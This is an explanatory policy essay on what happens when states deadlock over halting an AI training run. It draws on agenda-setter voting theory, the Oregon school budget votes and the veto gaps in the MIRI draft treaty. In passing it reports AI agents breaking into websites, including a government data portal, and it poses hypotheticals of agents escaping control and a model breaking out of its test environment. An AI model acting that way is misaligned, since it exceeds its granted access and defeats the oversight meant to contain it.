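# Halt or continue: the default outcome when states deadlock over an AI training halt

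## What happens today if states disagree about halting an AI training run?

An AI training halt is an order to stop training an AI system partway through. Researchers and some policymakers have proposed an international agreement in which member states would commit to stopping a training run once they had confirmed that the system had reached a dangerous capability. Confirming this would take a vote or something similar, and members might not agree. They would therefore need a rule, written in advance, for what happens to the run if they deadlock.

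As of December 2026, no international agreement on halting AI training runs is in force, and no international body can order a company or government to stop training. When states disagree about a run, it therefore continues, although states never chose this default.

### Training runs, triggers and findings

A large AI model starts as an enormous set of numbers, called parameters, with more or less arbitrary values. Training adjusts these values. The developer feeds text and other data through the model on thousands of specialised chips, measures how far the output falls from the target, changes the parameters slightly, and repeats this for weeks or months. In later stages, the developer rewards the model for completing tasks. A frontier training run aims to produce a system at least as capable as the best in existence.

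Developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. They can stop a run and later resume it from a checkpoint, so a halt delays training and leaves hardware idle but does not destroy the work already done. Whoever holds the latest checkpoint could still use or copy the half-trained system, and an agreement that only stopped the chips would not prevent this.

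Nobody knows exactly what an AI system will be able to do until they test it. A capability trigger is a threshold, written into the agreement beforehand, that obliges the members to act once it is crossed. The subjects of these triggers are fairly predictable. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* listed, among the risks that concern both Washington and Beijing, attacks on infrastructure, help with building bioweapons, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) that escape control. A usable trigger has to be much narrower, such as "completes at least half of a fixed set of simulated break-ins to well-defended networks without human help". A finding is the formal decision that an AI system or training run has reached a capability for which the agreement requires a halt.

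A test score does not by itself settle whether a model has reached the trigger. Suppose testers set a model 20 of those simulated break-ins and it completes nine. Its score of 45% is below the trigger, but at the usual 95% confidence level it is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 66%. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would complete nine or fewer tasks in about 41% of such tests. Setting more tasks narrows the range, but the same model may do much better with clearer instructions, better tools or more time, so a low score may only reflect inadequate testing. Somebody also has to judge how well a simulated break-in predicts a real one.

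Much of the evidence is also secret. A government that doubts the danger would want to see the working attack code, the details of the pathogen test or the model itself, which the developer and its home state least want to hand over. An analysis in the defence policy publication War on the Rocks (2026) argues that, because AI is general-purpose and has both civilian and military uses, cheating on AI limits in general is hard to detect and states are reluctant to disclose what they have. Members of a deciding body could easily vote on different evidence, with the developer's home state seeing nearly everything and the others seeing only a summary.

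The states voting on a halt also have a stake in the result. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but "they have both professed the value of AI for global competition." A government voting on its own company's run, or on a rival's, has reasons to read an ambiguous score in the way that suits it. A wide margin of error and partly hidden evidence let it do so without obviously lying.

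### Three votes that can deadlock

A deadlock occurs when the deciding body reaches its deadline without enough votes for or against a finding. A seven-member body that votes by simple majority always reaches a result unless someone abstains. Deadlocks come from higher thresholds and vetoes. Powerful states tend to insist on one or the other before they accept binding decisions, as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council did. The default outcome is what happens under the rules after a deadlock.

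A body with power over a training run can deadlock over whether to start a halt, extend one that is about to expire, or lift one early. Its members can choose a different default for each decision.

| Vote | Question before the members | After a deadlock, if the default is to halt | After a deadlock, if the default is to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | Has the run reached the trigger? | Training stops | Training goes on |
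| Prolonging | Should the halt last beyond its end date? | The halt rolls over | The halt lapses and training resumes |
| Lifting | May training resume before the end date? | The halt stays in place | Training resumes early |

Suppose a council of seven states needs five votes to decide anything. Four members think a certain run has become dangerous, three do not, and nobody changes sides. The testers report on day 0, and the council has until day 30 to vote on a finding. The vote deadlocks at four to three, and under this agreement a deadlock over starting a halt stops the run for 90 days. On day 75 the developer's government asks to end the halt early because the developer has added safeguards. Three members agree and four refuse, so the council deadlocks again and the halt stays in place by default. On day 120 the 90 days run out. Four members want to extend the halt and three do not,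 but the default for a deadlock over extending a halt is to let it end, so training resumes.

This council has made no decisions in four months, yet the training run has stopped, stayed stopped and started again. If the drafters had let training continue after the first deadlock, the run would never have stopped and the later votes would not have come up.

In the example, the interim rule determines what the developer may do with the training run between day 0 and day 30, while the council deliberates. If training may continue as usual and the run needs only 20 more days, it will finish before the council's deadline, and a halt on day 30 will come too late. If the run must pause from day 0, the developer loses a month even though nobody has voted for a halt. An intermediate rule might let training continue but require the developer to keep the model off the market, or to store every checkpoint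 where inspectors can examine it. The interim rule hardly matters when the deadline is short, but it can matter more than the default when the deadline is long.

### The position in December 2026

Councils like this one exist only in draft agreements. Governments do have a new diplomatic process between the United States and China, the two states with the most advanced AI industries. After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). A first round took place in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), published on the 24th, while Xi Jinping was in Washington for a state visit.

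When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York before the visit, the US side proposed the dialogue for the fairly limited purpose of having each government notify the other of AI incidents that involve national security. War on the Rocks quoted Bessent as speaking of "moving from opaque to more transparency".

The two governments published their terms on 25 and 26 September, and the texts, printed together in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly the same. Both set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and provide for a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese State Council used "AI" and wrote "in November". The Associated Press judged that the summit had produced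 no major breakthroughs (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, ABC News, 2026).

Neither text defines "incident". Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the word would cover a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. A worrying test result in the middle of a training run might not count.

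Even a generous definition would not produce a halt. The analysis in War on the Rocks notes that the arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification and would not restrain AI development in either country. It classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that rivals take to keep each other informed and avoid an accidental war. The model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which American officials used to prevent misunderstandings during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Such measures can help a great deal in a crisis, but a state can drop them at will. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information on its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement of the same type.

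Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit, but the meeting added rather little. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would have been the step most relevant to a halt, since two governments that test in the same way are more likely to agree on a finding. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had issued new rules restricting remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected to them.

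Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain, when negotiations would start or how the guardrails would apply (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The same day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, no written statement from the talks included this agreement, which concerns the use of finished systems rather than their training. The presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

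If Chinese officials concluded tomorrow that a run in California was dangerous, they could raise it with Washington, through the new channel if it was working by then. US officials could disagree or decline to discuss it. There would be no vote or deadline, and no deadlock in the strict sense. The run would continue unless the developer or the US government stopped it. Trump has said that he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

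Some AI training stopped in 2026 because companies decided to stop it. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, announced what ABC News described as a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, scaled back his company's development. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, reported that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. The pause therefore continues by default, but OpenAI alone decides when that condition is met. It can start, prolong and lift the pause by itself, and no competitor has to follow it. Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

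Other governments had no say. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal, but Australia has no vote on when OpenAI resumes training and is not part of a channel between Washington and Beijing.

### Two candidate defaults

If states created a body with power over training runs, they would have to choose between two default rules for each of the three votes. Under halt-by-default, training stops, or stays stopped, unless enough members vote to let it proceed. Under continue-by-default, training goes on unless enough members vote to stop it. Three tests help compare the two rules.

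One consideration in choosing a default is the harm it does when it is wrong. A deadlocked body does not know whether the training run is dangerous, so either default will sometimes be a mistake. Members may halt training that was not dangerous or let dangerous training continue. Which mistake is worse depends on how likely each one is, how much harm it does, and whether anyone can repair that harm afterwards.

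A second test is whether the default gives members a reason to stall. A member who likes the default only has to keep the other side from winning a vote. In the council of seven, three members can do this, and they may find it worthwhile to ask for another round of testing whatever they privately believe about the run.

Finally, the default affects what each state can demand in return for its vote, and perhaps whether it joins the agreement at all. During a halt, leading states, whose developers are at the frontier of AI capability, lose time in the lead, while lagging states, whose developers are months or more behind, may gain time to catch up. Relative position already seems to matter for much smaller commitments. Chan thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more room to approve even the present talks.

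## How does the default outcome shape what a council can agree?

A default outcome can shape a council's decisions without taking effect. Members judge a proposal against what will happen if it fails. A member that fears the default will accept terms it would otherwise refuse, and whoever writes the proposal can take advantage of that.

In the 1970s, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out how the default outcome shapes what voters will agree to. They looked at local votes on school budgets, which have little to do with AI but are easy to study because some American states set by law what a school district may spend if the vote fails.

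### One proposal and one vote

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, considered a vote in which only one person or office, the agenda setter, can make a proposal. Their typical setter is a school superintendent who wants the largest budget available. The superintendent proposes a budget, and residents accept or reject it by majority vote. If they reject it, spending goes to a level that the law fixed in advance and that the superintendent cannot change, such as last year's budget or zero. Romer and Rosenthal call this default outcome the status quo or the reversion point.

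Every resident has a favourite budget, and likes other budgets less the further they are above or below it. Residents vote for any proposal they like at least as much as the default. Suppose a resident would ideally spend $1,000 per pupil. If the default is $900, she will probably reject $1,200, because she prefers $900. If the default is zero and the schools will close, she may well accept $1,500. Her preferences are the same in both cases, but the worse default widens the range of proposals she will accept. The superintendent, who knows everyone's preferences, proposes the largest budget that at least half of the voters will accept.

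Romer and Rosenthal's first proposition compares two defaults, one of which leaves at least one voter worse off than the other does and nobody better off. The budget that passes under the worse default is at least as large as the one that passes under the better default, even if the worse default involves less spending. Anyone who would vote for a budget over the better default would also vote for it over the worse one, so the worse default never takes an option away from the setter and often adds some. A superintendent who wants a big budget should therefore prefer a law that closes the schools after a failed vote.

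The second proposition holds even when voters disagree about which of two defaults is worse, as they often do. It covers defaults that differ only in amount and are funded by the same taxes. The median voter is the one whose favourite budget falls in the middle when voters are ranked by favourite budget. If the default is at or above the median voter's favourite, no increase can win a majority and the setter must accept the default. If the default is below that point, lowering it further leaves the approved budget the same or higher.

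A rule meant to discipline officials can strengthen them. In 1976 a bill before Congress would have made federal programmes justify their budgets from zero at least every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that the bill might increase spending. If a majority would never let a programme lapse, the agency running it could ask for more money than it would get if the default were last year's budget.

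### Five members and a chair

The same reasoning works for a council deciding how tightly to restrict an AI training run. Strictness can be measured on a scale from 0 (no limit) to 10 (a full halt), with settings in between that might let training continue under inspection or at a smaller size. The council would formally vote yes or no on a finding, but the scale represents the terms governments would bargain over before the vote. The default is 0 under continue-by-default and 10 under halt-by-default.

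The council has five members, whose ideal points are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Each member prefers outcomes closer to its ideal point, is indifferent between outcomes equally far from it on either side, and votes yes if it is indifferent. A nonvoting chair writes one proposal, which the members can only accept or reject.

If the default is 0, member 1 is one step away from it and accepts anything up to 2, which is also one step away. Member 3 accepts anything up to 6, and members 5, 7 and 9 accept anything up to 10. If the council needs all five votes, a strict chair can get no further than 2. If it needs three, a strict chair who wants 8 can pass it with the votes of members 5, 7 and 9.

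A default of 10, a full halt, works the same way in reverse. Under unanimity, a lenient chair can go no lower than 8, because member 9 accepts nothing below it. If only three votes are needed, a chair who wants 2 gets it, because members 1, 3 and 5 all like 2 at least as much as a full halt.

With a default of 4 and three votes needed, the strict chair can pass a much narrower range of proposals. She still needs member 5, who is now only one step from the default and accepts nothing above 6, so she gets 6 instead of the 8 she wanted. The table gives the strict chair's result first and the lenient chair's second.

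| Default | All five votes needed | Four votes needed | Three votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (continue) | 2 / 2 | 6 / 2 | 8 / 2 |
| 4 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 6 / 4 |
| 10 (halt) | 8 / 8 | 8 / 4 | 8 / 2 |

Under unanimity, the result depends only on the default, not on the chair. Any default from 1 to 9 stays in place because every move away from it makes somebody worse off. Under majority rule, the strict chair gets 8 and the lenient chair gets 2 with a default of either 0 or 10, so it makes no difference whether the agreement halts or continues by default.

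A negotiator who worries about the default should first ask how many votes a decision takes. If it must be unanimous, choosing the default nearly decides the outcome. If a bare majority is enough, an extreme default in either direction helps the chair, who writes the proposal, so states would do better to contest the chair than the default. Under majority rule, the default that restrains the chair most is 5, the median member's ideal, because no chair can move the council away from it.

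Real councils would probably fall somewhere between the two. With four votes needed, both the default and the chair matter. The default also changes which member is pivotal, meaning whose vote decides whether the proposal passes. Against a default of 0, the strict chair has to win over member 3, while against a default of 10, the lenient chair has to win over member 7. Romer and Rosenthal found the same thing in a three-voter example about a highway department that wants to tear down a bridge and build a new one. When the old bridge is very bad, voter 2 decides how much the department can spend. As the old bridge improves, the deciding vote passes to voter 1, then to voter 3, then back to 2 and finally to 1.

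Almost everybody in a school district wants some schools, so a default budget of zero frightens nearly all the voters, whereas a full halt frightens member 1 and is very nearly what member 9 wants. The first proposition applies only when all the members rank the two defaults the same way, so it does not help in choosing between 0 and 10. A default that the pivotal member dislikes strengthens the chair.

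### Vetoes

Under unanimity each of the five members has a veto, but some vetoes give more power than others. With a default of 0, member 1 can use its veto to keep the council at 2 or below. Member 9 can veto a proposal of 2 as too lax, but the result would be 0, which member 9 likes even less. The other members know this, so member 9 cannot credibly threaten a veto.

Kiewiet and McCubbins, in *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions*, found this imbalance in the US budget. If Congress and the president have not agreed on an agency's funding when the fiscal year begins, Congress normally passes a stopgap measure. For over a century, these measures have followed much the same formula, funding the agency at last year's rate or the rate in the pending bill, whichever is lower. Because this default is low, a president who wants to spend less than Congress can credibly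 threaten a veto, but one who wants to spend more cannot, since a veto would lead to even less money. Using data on 43 federal programmes and agencies after the Second World War, they found that presidents' requests affected budgets much more when the president wanted less than Congress did.

A high default reverses which side a veto helps. Farm price supports were an exception at the time of the study because they would have reverted by default to the levels in a 1938 law, well above the existing ones. A veto therefore helped only a president who wanted to spend more. By the same logic, a veto over decisions on AI training would help cautious states if the default is to halt and permissive states if the default is to continue.

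Kiewiet and McCubbins's account also raises doubt about whether extreme defaults are credible. By law, an agency without an appropriation gets no funding, and the committee that writes the spending bills could use this to extract almost anything from the rest of Congress. It rarely tries, because its members do not want the agencies to close either, which makes the threat hard to believe. The account describes the stopgap formula as insurance for other members against extortion by the committee. An AI council might similarly avoid its default by always reopening talks the day after a halt began. Governments would learn to expect this, and the halt in the treaty would lose most of its force as a threat.

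### The Oregon school votes

Romer and Rosenthal proposed to test their model in Oregon. In the 1970s, an Oregon school district could spend without voter approval only an amount based on its 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year. By 1971 each dollar of that base had grown to about $25, but many districts had little or no base. Their defaults had therefore been set more than half a century earlier, for reasons unrelated to what schools needed in the 1970s, and superintendents could not change them.

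Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied budget votes in 111 school districts for the school year 1971-72. They estimated that schools could not open on less than about $211 per student. In districts where voters saw the default budget as just below that level, the proposed budget was 14.3% higher than in districts just above it, after allowing for income, the tax cost to households and the number of students per family. The threat of closing the schools evidently raised the proposed budget. The standard error of the 14.3% estimate is about a third of its size, so the effect is distinguishable from zero but its exact size is uncertain.

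Above the threshold, the second proposition implies that proposals should keep falling as the default rises towards what the median voter wants. In the estimates they rose slightly, by about 1.9% for every 10% increase in the default. At that rate, a district whose default was about twice the threshold asked for as much as one whose schools would have had to close. The rise may not contradict the theory, which gives no clear prediction once turnout is uncertain, but the strong evidence is for the jump at the threshold. Proposals seem to respond differently to the default once people find it tolerable.

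Voters' beliefs about the default also mattered. State aid averaged $229 per student and would have put nearly every district above the threshold, but residents voted as if almost none of it existed. Many probably thought, wrongly, that a no vote would close the schools. Members of an AI council could make a similar mistake, for instance by assuming that a developer would continue a training run at full speed after a deadlock when it was about to pause on its own.

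Sometimes the threat to close schools was real. In Sandy, Oregon, the school board cut $114,000 from its budget and told voters that the schools would have to close if they rejected a $2.2 million property tax. The levy failed by 35 votes and the schools closed three days later, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). By the end of November the district was preparing to ask voters for the fourth time. The estimates in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, which cover votes from 1981 to 1986, indicate that large districts used low defaults and implicit threats of closure to get more money than residents wanted to spend.

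After a series of such closures, Oregon changed the default. From 1987, a "safety net" let a district that lost its vote keep the previous year's tax rate, though not raise it, instead of having to close its schools. *The twilight of the setter?* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) compared the votes before the change with those of 1987 to 1990 and found that the safety net sharply limited the setter's ability to use the default as a threat to win approval for relatively large budgets.

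A before-and-after comparison in a single state cannot rule out a change in voters' mood, and Oregon did have a tax revolt in the 1980s. However, the earlier studies compared different districts in the same years and support the same conclusion. The basic prediction that a very bad default helps the proposer is about as well supported as one could hope for from a setting with so many votes and such clear rules.

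All 111 districts in the 1971 sample eventually passed a budget, but in the first year of the safety net 38 districts fell back on the default, and officials expected as many as 54 in the second (Education Week (1988)). By May 1989 the number was 48 of the state's 303 districts (Mathis (1989), *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week*). Josephine County, one of the worst off, had $800,000 less revenue than two years before. It had laid off 65 employees, stopped its school buses for a time and no longer had any art, music or physical education teachers. The comparison is rough because the samples and years differ, but it makes sense that people reject more proposals when rejection does them less harm. An AI council with a bearable default should expect more modest proposals and more deadlocks, even if no one stalls on purpose.

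### When the chair guesses wrong, tries again or wants something else

Romer and Rosenthal's model assumes that the agenda setter knows what every voter wants, makes a single proposal and always wants more spending. Data from Oregon can be used to test the first two assumptions, and data from New York the third.

If superintendents knew voters' preferences exactly, they would ask for the largest budget that half the voters would accept, and every vote would barely pass. The average yes vote in the first round in 1971 was 53.5%, close to a bare majority. Ladha and colleagues estimated that superintendents' errors were typically within about 6% of the budget. But asking for even $50 too much per student, on a mean proposal of $957, would have cut the expected yes vote from 53.5% to 44.6%.

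Diplomats would know less about each other than a superintendent knows about the neighbours, particularly if much of the evidence on a training run is secret. Suppose the strict chair in the five-member council, with a default of 0 and three votes needed, believes that the middle member's ideal is 5 when it is really 3.5. She proposes 8. The middle member accepts nothing above 7, so the vote fails by three to two and the run continues without any limit, although four of the five members would have preferred a strictness of 5. With a default of 4, the same mistake would have left the strictness at 4. An extreme default gives a well-informed chair more power, but it also leads to a worse outcome when the chair misjudges the other members.

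Oregon superintendents could also try again after voters rejected a budget. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal 1979) extended the model to uncertain turnout and a series of votes. Under those assumptions, a setter should open high and lower the request a little after each defeat. Oregon's superintendents mostly did not do this. Of the 42 districts that lost the first vote, 16 proposed the same budget again, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their request by more than 2%. Still, 25 of the 42 won on the second attempt, 13 on the third and four on the fourth.

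Ladha and colleagues suspect that voters' behavior changed between votes. Turnout rose in later votes, perhaps most among people afraid of a shutdown, and in some districts the number of no votes fell even though more people voted. In a Michigan district they cite, a budget failed, then passed unchanged at a second vote in which more women with school-age children took part. A chair facing an extreme default may therefore do better by waiting than by compromising, as long as the deadline leaves time for another vote.

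Setters do not always want more. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992), which covers 544 New York school districts, found that large districts behaved more like budget-maximisers, while proposals in small districts were closer to what the median voter wanted. The chair of an AI council might also be a moderate. In the five-member example, a chair who wants 5 gets 5 under majority rule whether the default is 0 or 10. Under unanimity, the same chair gets only 2 from a default of 0, because member 1 can still veto anything higher.

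A council also does not have to give one person a monopoly on proposals. If any member could offer amendments and a simple majority decided, successive amendments would bring the members to 5, whatever the default. The school results depend heavily on the superintendent being the only person who could put a budget on the ballot.

### A chair who can keep proposing

In Oregon a successful vote ended the matter for the year. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, studied a setter who can make a proposal in each of a fixed number of rounds. A proposal that passes becomes the default for the next round, and the policy still standing after the last round takes effect. The setter can base each proposal on earlier votes, but neither she nor the voters can make binding promises about later rounds. At each vote, the voters work out where a yes and a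 no will eventually lead. Ali and colleagues proved that, given enough rounds, the setter gets her favourite policy whatever the initial default, provided that for every other policy there is some alternative that both she and a majority of the voters prefer. They call this condition manipulability.

Their own illustration has four policies, w, x, y and z, and works with as few as three voters:

| | Ranking, from best to worst |
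|---|---|
| Setter | w, x, y, z |
| Voter 1 | z, w, x, y |
| Voter 2 | x, y, z, w |
| Voter 3 | y, z, w, x |

The default is z, the setter's least favourite policy. Two of the three voters prefer y to z, two prefer x to y, and two prefer w to x, so the setter can move the policy one step in her direction in any last round. With a single round, she would get y.

With three rounds, she starts by proposing y. Voter 1 votes for y despite ranking it last. If y passes, the two remaining rounds will take the council to x and then to w. If y fails, they will take it from z to y and then to x. The first vote is therefore a choice between w and x, and voters 1 and 3 prefer w. The same two voters approve x in the second round and w in the third. The council ends up with w, although all three voters prefer z, where they started. They cannot hold on to z because voter 1 knows that voters 2 and 3 would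 take y over z in the last round.

If a training council worked like this, the choice between halting and continuing by default would matter little under majority rule. But the theorem depends on several conditions, some of which the drafters control.

Manipulability fails when the council is choosing a point on a single scale. If the default lies between the chair's favourite and the median member's ideal, no move can please both the chair and a majority. In the five-member council, a strict chair who starts from a default of 4 gets 6 in the first round and stays there, however many more proposals she makes. A school budget is also a single number, so the Oregon evidence does not contradict the theorem. Ali and colleagues showed that manipulability almost always holds for policies with three or more dimensions in the standard model, where members judge a policy by its distance from their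 ideal.

A real package on AI training could easily cover three issues, such as how strict the limit is, how long it lasts and how much inspectors may see. A chair with only one or two issues under negotiation would have good reason to add another, even one already settled the way she liked.

Money or other side payments make any problem manipulable, as long as no single member has a veto. They also reduce the number of rounds needed. Ali and colleagues showed that it is always enough to have as many rounds as the number of voters divided by the number whose votes the setter can do without, rounded up. Three rounds are enough for any threshold up to two-thirds. A council of seven states that needs five votes can do without two, so four rounds are enough. The setter does not have to pay anyone, because the possibility of shifting benefits from one member to another lets her play them off against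 each other. This does not work under unanimity, because every member has a veto and can hold out for at least as much as the default would give it.

The rounds also have to end on a known date. Ali and colleagues point to earlier models without a final round, in which members can always reconsider and the setter is much weaker. A deadline stops members from talking forever, but drafters might overlook that it also gives a good deal of power to a chair who may make several proposals before then. Rotating the chair would not necessarily solve the problem, because in a related model of spending bills with changing proposers, whoever proposes last is in effect a dictator.

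The theorem also does not establish how real voters behave, and it makes the demanding assumption that they foresee every later round correctly. Ali and colleagues cite research showing that committee chairs in Congress have disproportionate influence, which is consistent with their result but also with simpler explanations. The school votes are a reason for caution, since superintendents who lost a vote did not appear to plan ahead or to learn much from the defeat.

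A council that wanted its default to still influence what it agrees under majority rule could limit the chair to one proposal, or vote only on how strict a halt should be and leave chip sales and compensation to other talks. The five-member results would then apply again, including the advantage that an extreme default gives the chair.

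## What do existing AI proposals do when the decision-makers are split?

Several groups have drafted agreements that would create a council like this or give its job to another body. The drafts rarely mention defaults by name, but nearly all contain some, and under a single draft training can stop after one kind of disagreement and continue after another.

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects catastrophe if developers use present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They offer the text as an example for negotiators and accept that the political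 will to adopt it does not yet exist.

### A ban that needs no vote

Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations performed by the chips). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The ban would cover every frontier run, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

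This ban applies without a finding by any council. The drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they limited the amount of computing instead because it is easy to define and measure in advance, unlike a capability. Disputes over test scores and secret evidence could deadlock a council, but under this ban a frontier run stays illegal regardless until the threshold changes, and either the United States or China can block a change.

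A fixed compute threshold restricts capabilities less over time, however. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years while the two governments failed to agree on a lower threshold, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would produce roughly what 2.7 × 10^25 would have produced at the start. Scher and colleagues also propose banning research into more efficient training methods to prevent this. If that ban were not fully effective, a deadlock over the threshold would let capabilities gradually rise, even though the rule still looked like a halt.

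### Four kinds of disagreement

An Executive Council governs the agreement, and at first its only members are the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General whom the Council appoints, monitors chips and training runs day to day. The two countries could disagree in four situations, and the default outcome depends on the situation.

**Council decisions.** Under Article III, all "proactive" Council decisions need consensus, and without it "the proposed changes are not adopted". With two members, either one can block a proposal. The existing rules then stay in place, whether the proposal would have tightened or loosened them. For example, a proposed cap on annual chip production does not take effect, and a proposed transfer of chip-making equipment between member states does not go ahead.

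The same rule covers challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a site where a state suspects cheating. Article X requires the Council's consensus for each one and makes no exception for a site on a Council member's own territory. As written, China or the United States could refuse an inspection on its own soil. Either could also withhold its agreement when the Council decides whether it has violated the treaty.

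After such a deadlock, Article XII allows a state with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence to act alone. It should normally try sanctions and similar measures first, but it may then sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or launch a military strike. The Council reviews the action afterwards, and the state that took it can again withhold its agreement. A government that blocks an inspection may therefore face these measures as well as the continuation of the existing rules.

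The draft has some short deadlines, which Scher and colleagues hope will persuade states to wait for a ruling before they strike. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. But the Council has no deadline for its own ruling. Article III also doesn't define "proactive" or specify when consensus has failed, so a member could keep a proposal under discussion for months without voting against it.

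If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size at which chip clusters need monitoring, or the boundaries of the banned research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

Suppose the Director-General lowers the ban's threshold to 3 × 10^23 FLOP on 1 March because some monitored models have turned out more capable than expected. An American developer has to shelve a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP. China wants to keep the lower limit and the United States does not, so the old threshold returns on 31 March. By the drafters' figures, sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. At the same efficiency, a thousand H100s would complete the shelved run in about six days, so the developer could finish it in the first week of April. The emergency measure would have delayed the run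 by a month.

The thirty days may not be guaranteed either. Each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, and the draft does not specify whether a member can veto an emergency change on the first day or only after the thirty days are over. But nothing in Article III stops the Director-General from issuing the same change again on day 31. One member could not dismiss a Director-General who kept doing this, because a recall is a Council decision and presumably needs consensus. That member could refuse to agree on a successor when the four-year term ends, though, and the draft has no rule for a vacancy.

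Before any training run above 10^22 FLOP begins, inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the facility and approve the run in writing. Either can withhold approval or demand changes, with no time limit and no duty to give reasons, and the draft provides no specific appeal. If the two inspectors disagree, the run does not start.

This is a clear case of halt-by-default, and it applies to every member state. A French laboratory would need the signatures of an American and a Chinese inspector, but a French inspector would have no say over a run in California. Scher and colleagues soften the rule in one way, by letting the technical body create exemptions for work such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, some with a presumption of approval. Either Council member can veto an exemption, and it is unclear from the draft whether the presumption also binds the two inspectors.

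**Runs already under way.** Inspectors give their approval before training starts, and the draft has no procedure for withdrawing it. During a run, the technical body can request checkpoints. If monitoring shows worrying capabilities or behaviour, the body can order a pause that lasts until it considers the run safe. This pause order is the closest thing in the draft to a finding, and its default is the most doubtful in the draft.

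### Could a state lift a pause on its own run?

Suppose the technical body pauses an American training run because the half-trained model has begun to break out of its test environment. Article III gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions. A pause order is such a decision, and neither Article III nor Article IV bars a member from vetoing an order against its own developer. On a plain reading, the United States could veto the order the same day and the run would continue.

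A lawyer acting for China could reply that the veto does not cover pauses, for two reasons. An earlier paragraph of Article III applies the veto to the technical body's "recommendations", and an order is more than a recommendation. The paragraph of Article IV on exemptions mentions the veto, while the one on pauses does not, so perhaps the drafters did not intend the veto to apply to pauses.

Neither reply is very strong. The veto over "decisions" is a general rule that does not need repeating in each article, and Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that any Council member can veto the technical body's rapid decisions. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the draft, also mentions the veto without any exception for pauses. A state could probably lift a pause on its own run, though the drafters may not have intended this.

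The veto could also prolong a pause. The technical body's conclusion that the run is safe again is also a decision, so China could veto it. The draft does not specify what happens if one state vetoes the pause and the other vetoes its end. The United States would probably prevail, because the veto has no time limit and Washington could still veto the original order, which would end the pause.

China could respond by having its inspectors refuse to approve the next American run, which might be expensive for a developer that trains many models. Article XII would help less, since it covers activities that aim at superintelligence in violation of the treaty. A run that both countries' inspectors approved, and whose pause the United States vetoed under the treaty's rules, may not violate the treaty.

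Article VII has a similar weakness. If the technical body judges that it cannot verify what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off, so unresolved doubt leads to a shutdown. But that judgement is also a decision of the technical body, which the home state could presumably veto.

These gaps affect only training runs below 10^24 FLOP, which Scher and colleagues do not expect to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms. The pause order is mainly a safeguard in case they are wrong or the threshold becomes outdated, and in either case the home state may have strong reasons to keep training. A sentence barring members from vetoing a pause within their own jurisdiction would remove most of the problem.

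### An earlier version with fifteen members

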